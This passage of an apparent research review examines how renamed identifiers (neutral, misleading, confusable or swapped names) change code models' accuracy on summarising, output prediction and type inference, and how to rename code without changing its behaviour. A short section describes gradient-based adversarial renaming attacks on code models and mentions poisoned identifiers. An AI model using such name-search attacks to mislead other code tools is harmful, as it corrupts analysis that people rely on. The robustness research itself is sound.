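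In code completion, the name may be the only statement of what the programmer wants. Face/Off took functions from HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, removed the written descriptions, and gave models the first line and part of the body. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, completed 88% correctly with original names, 84% with neutral names and 73% with misleading ones. The 84% is surprisingly high, since neither a name nor a description stated what those functions were for. Either the model inferred the purpose from the opening lines or it recognised the problems, which have been public since 2021.

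One of these functions computes how far numbers lie from their average. When it was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo didn't use the average that the code had already calculated, and wrote code to count even and odd numbers. This failed the tests, but a programmer asked to finish a function with that name might well do the same. Feitelson makes a similar objection to a well-known experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich, in which programmers had to fill in a missing `<` or `>`. The code was meant to find a minimum but called the variable `max`, and the only clue to its real purpose was the variable's large starting value. A wrong answer could mean that a participant didn't understand the code, or only that the name misled them.

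### Lost help or wrong directions

Misleading names can lower a score because the reader loses the help of good names or because the misleading names suggest a wrong answer. Neutral names separate these causes, since they remove the help without suggesting a wrong answer.

Shen and colleagues first asked models whether a description matched a function. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 88% with original names, 80% with neutral names and 68% with misleading ones. It never accepted a wrong description with original or neutral names, so the drop between those two conditions came entirely from rejecting more correct descriptions. It accepted 77% of these with original names and 59% with neutral ones. The model may have understood the code equally well in both cases but required more evidence to answer yes when the names were neutral.

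The researchers then showed each model the correct description and the donor's description together and asked it to choose between them, so a tendency to answer yes could no longer affect the result.

| Model, all from 2024 | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (January) | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B (April) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (June) | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
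| GPT-4o-mini (July) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Neutral names did not lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, so the rest of the code was enough to identify the right description. But when the names pointed to the donor, the model chose the donor's description 24% of the time. Lost information can't explain these errors, so they are the study's best evidence that these models gave names too much weight.

This result still doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini followed the names every time it was wrong. With only two options, every mistake counts as choosing the donor's description. If the conflict between names and code had left the model guessing on 47% of the functions, it would have scored the same 76%. Adding a third description, unrelated to either function, would distinguish guessing from following the names, because a model that was guessing would pick it about as often as the donor's.

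The summarising experiment included such a comparison. The researchers replaced the names in function A with those from a donor function, B, and had a model summarise the result in one sentence. They then measured how similar the summary was to descriptions of A, B and an unrelated function. The summary was most similar to A's description, but it was more similar to B's than to the unrelated function's, which would not be expected if misleading names only confused the model. The pattern was the same when they compared the summary with the model's own summaries of the functions under their original names. The donor's names seem to have made the summaries somewhat more like descriptions of the donor.

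The similarity scores count shared words and phrases. "Counts the prices greater than the floor" is a correct summary of `sum_below`, but it shares "prices" and "floor" with the donor's description, "Adds up the prices below the floor". A model that understood the code but used the new vocabulary would therefore appear to have moved toward the donor's description. For the same reason, a correct summary of neutrally named code will score lower if it lacks the subject words of the original.

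These scores can also be nearly insensitive to what a program does. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of the original functions scored 18.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, one of these scores. Its summaries scored 15.0 both when the functions had neutral names and when the researchers shuffled all the words and symbols of the original code into random order. A grader who checks each statement about behaviour, such as whether the summary says "count" or "add up", or "above" or "below", would be more useful. Le and colleagues, in *When Names Disappear*, had GPT-4o grade summaries for meaning, and found that the harm from renaming depended heavily on the kind of code.

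Face/Off also tested whether it helped to warn models that the names might have changed and instruct them to substitute neutral ones before summarising. Some scores under misleading names rose, but none reached the score for the original names.

### A control in which the code settles the type

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using names can help models on all four of their main tasks. They therefore added a type-inference test with 317 variables from 217 Python projects. They used an automatic screen to select variables whose type was clear from nearby code, such as a value assigned to the variable or an operation performed on it. They removed comments and annotations that revealed the type, and asked each model to choose one of 15 types. They then changed only the variable's own name, either to a placeholder or to a real name usually given to variables of a different type.

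| Model | Original name | Neutral name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024) | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |

Renaming changed accuracy by between -3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes from the original name was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with misleading names than with neutral ones.

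This limits the claim that models over-rely on names. When the code made a variable's type clear, the models usually followed it, even if the name was misleading. The large drops came in tasks where names often carry information that the code doesn't, so part of those drops may reflect a reasonable habit of relying on names. The choice between two descriptions fits this explanation less well, because the neutral-name scores show that the code was sufficient there too. The difficulty of using the evidence may also matter, since one line can reveal a variable's type, but a reader has to combine several lines to see what a function does.

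The control has its own weaknesses, however. It changed only one name, while the main experiments changed every eligible name at once. It also changed the kind of name that seems to matter least. When the researchers replaced a single identifier before asking for a summary, the average ROUGE-L score was 16.8 for a function's name and 19.0 for a local variable. Most of the types were simple, and models nearly always got them right, which left little room for names to help. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's significant difference ran from 1.2 to 9.8 points, so a test of this size could miss a drop of three or four points.

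*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) found that renaming variables and making similar edits could turn correct type predictions into wrong ones. But it kept editing each program until the model failed, so its result is consistent with the control, which suggests that a single change of name seldom causes such a failure when the type is obvious.

All the models in Face/Off date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so the size of their drops is a poor guide to models from late 2026. But names still matter. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, kept wrong but plausible names in code it reconstructed.

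### What can stand in for time

Even when people and models do the same task, researchers may measure different things. Wyrich and colleagues found that 70 of the 95 human studies they reviewed measured correctness, and that the most common combination, in 23 studies, was correctness and time. The clearest effects of names on programmers have been on speed. But model studies such as Face/Off usually report only accuracy or a similar score, so they would miss such effects.

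Accuracy can't simply replace time as a measure, because the two may reflect different problems. Feitelson describes an experiment by Ajami and colleagues in which programmers took slightly longer over loops that counted down, but made more errors on loops with an unusual start or end. The suggested explanation is that programmers take longer when code is difficult and make errors when it surprises them. Feitelson therefore warns against combining time and accuracy into one score when code contains misleading elements.

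A model's response time in seconds is a poor substitute for human time, since it depends on the hardware and how busy it is. The length of the model's reasoning, counted in tokens, is more promising. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that it tracks human reaction times across several tasks, though *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words. Using it as a stand-in means assuming that extra tokens represent extra work on the problem, and there are several ways this can fail:

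- **Habits of style.** *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the first word of a model's reasoning on HumanEval problems. When a small Qwen model began with "First" instead of "Okay" or "Alright", the rest of its reasoning shrank from about 2,760 to 2,090 tokens in one test, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 83.7%.
- **Longer names.** Random names in *ALIAS* split into many short tokens and made the average specification 12% longer. A model that repeats such names will write more tokens without doing more work. Testers can choose names with equal token counts, or adjust for length statistically, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) did for both people and models.
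- **Surprise.** *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) found that GPT-5, from August 2025, used more tokens on programs in an unfamiliar form. If surprise makes people err and makes models write more, human time and reasoning length won't correspond.

A limit on reasoning length will also leave some answers unfinished, and a tester who counts these as wrong could mistake slow reasoning for bad reasoning. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats right, wrong and unfinished answers as competing outcomes under a token limit. Human studies have a similar problem with wrong answers, which don't show how long a correct answer would have taken. If a programmer answers wrongly after 140 seconds, Feitelson suggests treating that time as a minimum instead of discarding it, since a correct answer would presumably have taken longer.

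The other candidate is token probability. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so a tester can compare the probability of the correct answer with that of the answer the names suggest. Suppose misleading names lower the probability of the correct answer, 2, from 95% to 70% and raise that of the suggested answer, 3, from 1% to 25%. The model's most likely answer is still 2, so its accuracy may not change, but the probabilities show that the names had an effect. This measure assumes that lower certainty in a model corresponds to slower responses in a person. It also works badly after a model has written out its reasoning, because the reasoning usually states the answer, which then has a probability close to 100%.

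A tester might instead measure how predictable the code is to the model, usually with perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), which is higher when the text is less predictable. Using perplexity in place of time assumes that less predictable code is harder. Renaming breaks that assumption, because an odd name can raise perplexity without adding any steps.

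### Matching the task to the question

| Research question | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reader work out what code does without helpful names? | Output prediction on self-contained functions, with original and neutral names | Accuracy on the final output and on intermediate values |
| Do misleading names pull the reader toward a wrong result? | Output prediction, with neutral and misleading names | How much more often the reader gives the name-implied answer |
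| Do names outweigh the code when the reader judges a function's purpose? | Choice between the correct description, the donor's and an unrelated one | How often the reader chooses each |
| Do names matter when the code gives a plain answer? | Type inference for variables whose type is clear from nearby code | Change in accuracy on the same variables |
| How much do names help the reader explain code? | Summarising | Correct and incorrect statements about behaviour |
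| Will a search tool find badly named code? | Code search | Rank of the right function |
| Will a coding assistant follow a bad name against clear instructions? | Completion with a written description | Tests passed, and how often the new code does what the name suggests |
| Do names hide bugs? | Defect finding with a separate description or a failing test | Bugs located, and false alarms on repaired code |
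| Do names make a task harder when the answers stay correct? | Output prediction that people and models nearly always get right | Time for people; for models, reasoning length adjusted for the length of names, or the probability of the correct answer if the model answers at once |

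## Choosing the replacement names

The new names determine how to interpret a drop in score. A reader who struggles with `var1` has lost the help of a meaningful name, while one who struggles with `sum_below` may have been misled. Researchers have used at least eight kinds of replacement names, several of which have no equivalent in the experiments on programmers.

| Replacement | What `count_above(values, limit)` might become | Human manipulation it copies | Hypothesis it tests |
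|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alternatives | `num_over(items, cutoff)` | None directly: experiments have studied how people choose such names, not how well they read them | The reader depends on the exact original words |
| Abbreviations | `cnt_abv(vals, lim)` | The shortened names of Hofmeister, Lawrie and Scanniello | The reader needs whole words |
| Single letters | `c(v, l)` | Lawrie's initials, or Hofmeister's letters in alphabetical order | The reader needs more than a hint |
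| Neutral placeholders | `func1(var1, var2)` | Nguyen's neutral variable names | The reader needs help from names |
| Visually confusable strings | `lI1l(lIl1, l1Il)` | None | The reader loses track of which name is which |
| Words from another field | `biopsy(enzymes, plasma)` | None exactly; Nguyen's names from unrelated programs come closest | Irrelevant meaning distracts the reader |
| Misleading names | `sum_below(prices, floor)` | Nguyen's misleading names | False meaning pulls the reader toward a wrong answer |
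| Swapped built-in names | The same names, in a program where `len` and `print` have traded jobs | None | Habit outweighs a rule stated in the code |

### Asking programmers for alternatives

A natural alternative is a name that another programmer might have chosen for the same thing. Such names are easy to find because programmers rarely choose the same one. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) described programming situations to 234 students and developers and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions. One situation involved a credit card that awards up to four benefit points a month. When the description was in Hebrew, 44 people suggested 35 different names for the constant 4.

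For each question, the researchers estimated the chance that two developers would pick the same name. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers used name *i*, the estimate is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ². Suppose ten developers name the second parameter of `count_above`, and five write `limit`, three `threshold` and two `cutoff`. The estimate would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. Across the 47 versions of the questions, the median was 6.9%. The highest was 64.6%, for a data structure representing a maze, which 28 of 35 people gave the same name.

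Even 6.9% is probably too high, because the formula also counts each answer as matching itself. In one case, 41 people named a function and produced 40 different names. The formula gives 2.6%, but only one of the 820 possible pairs of people agreed, which is about 0.1%. For the median question, leaving out self-matches reduces the figure from 6.9% to about 4%.

A tester can therefore collect natural alternatives by describing each variable to a few programmers and asking what they would call it. People reuse words from the description, so it needs careful wording. Nearly everyone who read about "benefits" in English put that word in the name, while people who read the Hebrew description also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". A tester who describes the parameter as a limit will mostly get `limit` back. Showing programmers examples of inputs and outputs might work better than a description.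 Taking all the names for a program from one person should keep them consistent.

Names that people choose freely can still be ambiguous. Of 100 people, 98 agreed that `arrangeFilesByName(files)` sorts a list of files. But 49 people thought `pay(hours, rate)` calculates a payment, and 36 thought it transfers the money. If an alternative like `pay` lowered a model's score, the tester couldn't tell whether the score fell because the model had depended on the original words or because the new name was unclear. Asking a second group what each candidate means would catch many ambiguous names.

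Replacing a program's names with natural alternatives that mean the same thing is useful for detecting recall. A reader who uses names for their meaning should do about equally well with the new names, but a model that recognises the program from its exact wording may do worse.

### Shortened and empty names

Abbreviations and single letters can remove more or less of a name's meaning, depending on how they are chosen. Programmers could easily decipher Lawrie's `isPriNum` but not Hofmeister's `cus`, so a tester who wants to compare a model with either group should shorten names the way that experiment did. The tester should also copy how the experiment chose single letters, because initials hint at the original names, while letters assigned in alphabetical order can mislead. For example, many programmers will assume that `i` counts the passes through a loop, even when it stands for something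 else.

Shortening also has little effect on code whose names are already short. In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues found that the median variable name was about two characters long in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and about eight in ClassEval, a set of Python classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on them) that more closely resembles everyday software.

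Neutral placeholders such as `var1` remove the words in the original names but may leave other clues. In *Identifier Name Similarities*, Wong, Abe and colleagues (2025) sorted the similar names in five open-source Java projects into seven categories. One category includes numbered names such as `cust1`, `cust2` and `cust3`, which programmers use for several objects of the same type. A reader used to this convention might expect `var1` and `var2` to have the same type, although in `func1` one is a list and the other is a number.

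The projects also contained names that are easy to mix up, such as `agentName` for a single name and `agentNames` for a collection. Wong and colleagues note that little research exists on the effect of such similarities, and Al Madi's experiment found no significant effect. Strings such as `lIl1` and `l1Il` are far harder to tell apart than these names. No study of human readers shows how much such strings should impair comprehension, so there is no human baseline to compare with a drop in a model's score.

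### Names with the wrong meaning

Misleading names occur in real code as well as in experiments. Feitelson and colleagues review work by Arnaoudova and colleagues on "linguistic antipatterns", such as a method whose name begins with `set` but which returns a value. Programmers expect a `set` method to change something and return nothing. Fakhoury and colleagues later combined brain imaging with eye tracking and found that these patterns are associated with greater mental effort.

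A tester can borrow misleading names from another function, as Face/Off does, or write them to contradict the code. Borrowing is easy to automate, but the borrowed names may not describe anything the program could plausibly do. Nguyen's `smoothArea`, which names a function that computes a number sequence, doesn't imply any particular wrong answer. A name written to contradict the code can imply a specific calculation, as `sum_below(prices, floor)` does, so the tester can count how often readers give that calculation's result.

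Words from another field, such as `biopsy(enzymes, plasma)`, don't imply any calculation. They test whether irrelevant meaning is distracting, so a tester shouldn't report them as misleading names.

A tester can measure how far a set of names departs from the original meaning. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues measured this semantic distance and found it much larger for their misleading names than for standard renaming, with little overlap between the two. They also found that models made more high-confidence errors when the renamed identifiers disrupted their predictions. A tester who records only whether answers are right or wrong would miss that difference in confidence.

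### Comparing four kinds of renaming

The most detailed comparison of replacement names is *When Names Disappear*, from October 2025. Le and colleagues replaced names with neutral placeholders, visually confusable strings, words from another field (such as `adrenaline_fd`) and misleading names (such as `compute_max` for a function that adds). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and three models from 2025: DeepSeek V3 (March version), Llama 4 Maverick (April) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B (July).

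The models first summarised code with and without its original names. GPT-4o graded every summary, including its own, on qualities such as faithfulness and how well it captured the code's purpose. Scores for summaries of whole classes fell sharply after renaming:

| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
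| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One class implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but when the names were replaced, it described the changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. This is a poor summary, though the renaming had removed the words that identified the game. Renaming harmed summaries of contest code much less, because the structure of that code often shows its purpose. For example, one function compares characters from the two ends of a string and makes each pair equal, and models described it as making a palindrome whatever its variables were called.

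For output prediction, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many branches, which left 37 classes and 96 contest solutions. They ran each question five times and told the models to trace the code step by step. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model and code | Original | Neutral | Confusable | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, classes | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
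| Qwen3-Coder, classes | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, classes | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4, classes | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, contest | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, contest | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, contest | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4, contest | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

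Le and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on naming cues, which may help models retrieve memorised answers. The contest results don't fit this well. Most names in contest code have little meaning to begin with. Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points with confusable strings but by only 3 with misleading names. Both kinds of renaming remove the original meaning, and misleading names add a false one. If losing that meaning caused the drop, GPT-4o should have done at least as badly with misleading names as with confusable strings. It scored 82.3% with misleading names, almost the same as with the originals, and 68.7% with confusable strings.

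A better explanation is that the model has trouble reading the strings. A model processes text as tokens, and a string such as `lI1lIl1` is likely to split into several tokens that also appear, in a different order, in other variables' names. To trace the program, the model has to copy these strings repeatedly, and one wrong character can produce another variable's name. False names such as `price` and `total` are easy to copy and tell apart. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but a tester could check the written traces for steps where the model used the wrong variable's value.

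The results for classes are less clear. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 again did much worse with confusable strings than with misleading names, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse with misleading names. Each of the 37 classes is worth 2.7 points, so those 3.6-point gaps amount to little more than one class. The gaps could be due to chance, or misleading names might do more harm in code where names normally carry more information.

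The study's memory test also suggests that lost recall wasn't the main cause. The test counted how often models answered a new input with the old input's output. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write the new inputs and left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave old outputs most often, mainly on contest code, and did so less often after renaming.

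Accuracy didn't fall most where recall did, as it should have if losing these memories explained the drops. Llama 4 returned fewer old outputs with misleading names than with confusable strings (three against five), but it was much more accurate with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never returned an old output on contest code, yet its accuracy there fell by 7.5 points with confusable strings. The test may undercount recall, since a new input could itself make a model less likely to repeat a stored answer. Even so, recall can't easily explain why confusable strings were so much worse.

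### Separating renaming from false comments

Some well-known figures on misleading text in code have little to do with renaming. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, on predicting the output of code. The test used 800 short functions written by a language model, from CRUXEval, and 479 questions about 85 human solutions, from LiveCodeBench. The researchers replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with neutral placeholders. In separate tests, they added false comments, print statements or hints.

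| Change to the code | Average change on CRUXEval | Average change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names only | −2.4 points | −8.2 points |
| Neutral names, rewritten conditions and useless code together | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| False print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| A plausible but false hint | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Only the first row measures renaming, and it shows the smallest drops. CodeCrash didn't test misleading names. A false comment can state a wrong conclusion in a full sentence and leaves the original names in place, so its effect is weak evidence of what a misleading name would do.

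The effect of neutral names varied widely by model and benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, lost 1.7 points on CRUXEval and 16.8 on LiveCodeBench, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash lost only 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to function names. Every CRUXEval function is already called `f`, so renaming removes only the names inside it. This fits Face/Off's finding that function names matter more than local variable names. But the LiveCodeBench questions reuse the same 85 solutions, so part of the larger drop could also come from a few solutions that models had memorised.

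These models had to answer almost immediately. Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from early 2025 (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B), but combined renaming with the rewritten conditions and useless code. The reasoning models' accuracy fell by at most 1.75 points, so renaming alone would probably have done little harm. But they wrote 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens, so the changes may have made the task harder without reducing accuracy much.

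False hints affected the reasoning models very differently. On LiveCodeBench, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting lost 28 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6. Citing the 28-point loss as evidence about identifiers would greatly overstate what the experiment found.

### Earlier tests and what later models did

Early renaming tests on models were often attacks. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Noam Yefet and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which the attacker chooses a local variable and searches for a new name that makes the model give a particular wrong prediction. Training normally uses calculations called gradients to adjust a model's internal numbers. The attack keeps those numbers fixed and uses gradients to adjust the name instead.

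A successful attack shows that some name can make the model fail, but not that ordinary names often do. Generalisation tests, such as those by Rabin and colleagues, address how often failures occur by applying rewrites that nobody has optimised to defeat the model. Later attacks came closer to ordinary code. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which even plausible new names caused failures, and training on such examples made the models more robust.

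In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied GraphCodeBERT, a small model from the CodeBERT family. They replaced names with random strings or with shuffled names, which might turn `bubble_sort` into `aes_encryption`. When they replaced every kind of name, the score for searching Java code fell from 70.4 to 17.4 with random strings and 17.0 with shuffled names. The score for deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing fell from 94.9 to 86.8 and 84.8, respectively.

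In this experiment, the difference between misleading and random names in code search was only 0.4 points, though *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* cites it as evidence that misleading names do more harm because they misdirect the model. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model on each renamed dataset, so a model that saw shuffled names could learn to disregard them. The experiment therefore shows how much useful information names contain, but not how far misleading names would fool a model trained on ordinary code. Face/Off changed only the test code, and there misleading names did far more harm to search than neutral ones.

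Swapping built-in names is a harsher test. Python supplies functions such as `len`, which returns a length, and `print`, which displays text, but a program can reassign their names. After the line `len, print = print, len`, a programmer who wants to display the length of `x` has to write `len(print(x))`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap like this before each of 1,000 functions from public code. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to the original body, which was now wrong, and to a corrected body with the two names exchanged.

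Every model, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex and Meta's OPT, gave the wrong body a higher probability than the correct one every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the gap tended to grow with model size. This measure partly reflects how likely a text is to occur, and programmers hardly ever swap `len` and `print`. But chat models also failed when the researchers showed them both versions and asked for the correct one. Anthropic's Claude models of the time chose correctly in 10–18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were consistently following the names' usual meanings.

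Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to fix this. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated the test with newer models, and the results varied greatly between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, scored 1.65%. GPT-4.1-nano, from April 2025, scored 2.8%, or 14.35% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 94.0%, though it was tested on only a tenth of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 is probably much larger than the other two, so its success may not be due to reasoning alone, but it shows that the failure in 2023 was not a permanent limit of language models.

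Models still struggled with a harder, related test in late 2025. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 frontier models a simplified version of C and written rules for how it works. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction. Another replaced the operators and keywords with symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. The best accuracy in predicting a program's final values was about 90% under the normal rules, and scores fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex.

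Swapped operators resemble misleading names, and unfamiliar symbols resemble neutral ones, but consistent renaming doesn't change the rules of the language. A programmer can ignore the word `floor` and still rely on everything they know about Python, but when `+` means minus, they have to suppress part of that knowledge. Swapped built-ins and operators therefore test how well a reader follows unusual rules, and a tester interested in ordinary identifiers can leave them out.

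### A minimum set of conditions

Five versions of each program are enough to distinguish the main effects of names.

| Version | Example | Compare it with | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `count_above(values, limit)` | – | This is the starting point |
| Natural alternative | `num_over(items, cutoff)` | Original | The reader depended on the exact words |
| Neutral | `func1(var1, var2)` | Natural alternative | The reader was getting help from meaningful names |
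| Matched control | `tin_olive(violin, cloud)` | Neutral | Longer or irrelevant names do harm |
| Misleading | `sum_below(prices, floor)` | Matched control | False meaning does harm |

The test needs the original version because it shows how the reader performs on code as programmers wrote it. The original is also the version most likely to be in a model's training data. If a model does well on the original and worse on every other version, including the natural alternative, it may be recalling the code from training.

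The natural alternative also shows how much scores vary among good names. Ideally, each program would have two such alternatives. If accuracy differs by four points between two sets of good names, a four-point drop with misleading names isn't convincing evidence that their false meaning caused the drop.

Experimenters need neutral names to separate the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of reading a misleading one, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. Most studies also include neutral names, so using them makes results easier to compare.

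A test of misleading names needs an input for which following the names gives a wrong answer that other likely mistakes don't give. In the earlier example, with the list [3, 8, 5, 9] and the limit 5, a reader who mistakes "greater than" for "greater than or equal to" also gets the name-implied answer, 3. With the list [3, 8, 4, 9, 7] and the same limit, the correct answer is 3 and the name-implied answer is 7. The same misreading now gives 3, so an answer of 7 is much better evidence that the reader followed the names.

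Testers are most likely to leave out the matched control. Names differ in length and in how they split into tokens, and models can react to these differences even when the meaning stays the same. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote names in different styles, such as `countAbove` and `count_above`, and measured how often the outcome changed, recording an average sensitivity of 9.26%. In Thimmaiah's human-written programs, swapping the operators left the median length at 81 tokens, but the unfamiliar symbols raised it to 142. A lower score with those symbols could therefore come from the longer text.

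Ordinary words unrelated to the program work better for this control than made-up words, which are hard to match to the original names in token count. A common word such as `floor` is often a single token, whereas an invented word of five letters usually splits into several. In `tin_olive(violin, cloud)`, each name has as many characters as its counterpart in `sum_below(prices, floor)`, and the words don't suggest any calculation. The tester still has to count the tokens separately for each model, because models split text in different ways.

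## Checking that only the names have changed

Even if the names are well chosen, the tester may accidentally change something else in the program while renaming. The answer key may then be wrong, or the renamed program may be harder for reasons unrelated to its names. Researchers make such mistakes more often than one might expect.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used 94 supposedly semantics-preserving transformations. Variable renaming was the most common, used in 25 of the 28 publications. They took 39 transformations from the published code of four projects, ran them on C and C++ functions from open-source software, and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 could change what a function did.

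Most transformed programs in the literature may still be correct, because one bad result was enough to fail a transformation and the projects had written their code for other datasets. One project's renaming tool, for instance, didn't allow for assembly code (low-level machine instructions) inside C functions. Another transformation moved a variable's definition into a loop, so a second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed there. Some of the 16 transformations that passed may also have faults too rare to show up in a sample of 20 functions.

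### The renaming procedure

A careful renaming takes seven steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together. A text search isn't enough, because replacing `value` with `price` throughout `count_above` would also turn `values` into `prices`.
2. Resolve the scopes. Find the binding that each identifier refers to, and group the places that share one. `count_above` has five groups.
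3. List the names that can safely change. These are the names that the supplied code defines, except any that something else looks up by spelling.
4. Choose a new name for each group. It must be legal in the language, must not be a keyword or the name of a built-in function, and should not occur anywhere else in the program.
5. Rewrite every reference in a single pass. If a tester swaps `low` and `high` one at a time, the first change calls both variables `high` and the second calls both `low`.
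6. Compare the two syntax trees with the names removed, then check that each reference still points to the same binding.
7. Run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, including any errors.

The rule in step 4 against reusing names is stricter than necessary, but it prevents two kinds of bug. In a collision, two variables in the same scope end up with one name. In capture, a new name takes over a reference that was meant for something else. Capture is easy to miss because the program usually still runs. This function doubles each price and adds up the results:

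```python
rate = 2

def total_cost(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price * rate
    return total
```

Suppose the tester renames `price` to `rate`:

```python
rate = 2

def total_cost(prices):
    total = 0
    for rate in prices:
        total = total + rate * rate
    return total
```

Inside the function, `rate` now means the current price, so the function squares each price instead of doubling it. For [3, 4], the original returns 14 and the renamed version returns 25.

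### What each check can catch

For the input [2, 2], both versions of `total_cost` return 8, so a test with only that input would miss the bug. Comparing the syntax trees with the names removed would miss it too, since both versions multiply one name by another in the same place. To catch it, the tester can replace each name with a number that identifies its binding. The original multiplies two different bindings, while the renamed version multiplies a binding by itself. Shen and colleagues included this kind of check, called alpha-equivalence, in their type-inference control, and also confirmed that every version parsed and compiled.

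Other studies have used weaker checks. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, inspected samples of their transformed programs. Spiess and colleagues re-ran each program on its original input. This guarantees a correct answer key for output prediction, because the model has to predict the result for that same input. But the renamed program may still do a different calculation, as the [2, 2] example shows, so the answer key could be wrong for any new input.

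*ALIAS* could use a much stronger check than a handful of tests, because a model checker for TLA+ explores every state that a small instance of a system can reach. It began with 146 specifications and kept the 111 that still passed the parser and model checker after renaming. The researchers also tested their grader, which compares behaviour, by planting errors in 105 specifications, and it rejected all of them. A tester working in Python could likewise add a few capture bugs on purpose and see whether the checks find them.

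For some languages, a renaming tool can be proved correct. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) describes a tool that either returns a renamed program or stops with an error. By the paper's strict standard, a renaming is correct if the program has the same set of possible behaviours before and after. The tool prints the new program from its syntax tree without trying to recover the original layout, so the two versions will differ in spacing as well as names unless the original is printed the same way.

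Language models can help look for errors, but they can't replace a compiler. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked models whether rewritten Java programs still behaved as before. In one program, the rewrite redirected a call from a method in class A to a method of the same name in class B. A model spotted the change and wrote a test that exposed it. In another case, a model repeatedly approved a program that didn't compile.

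### When the program depends on a name

Some names do affect behaviour, so the tester has to rename them everywhere at once or leave them alone.

| Where the name matters | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
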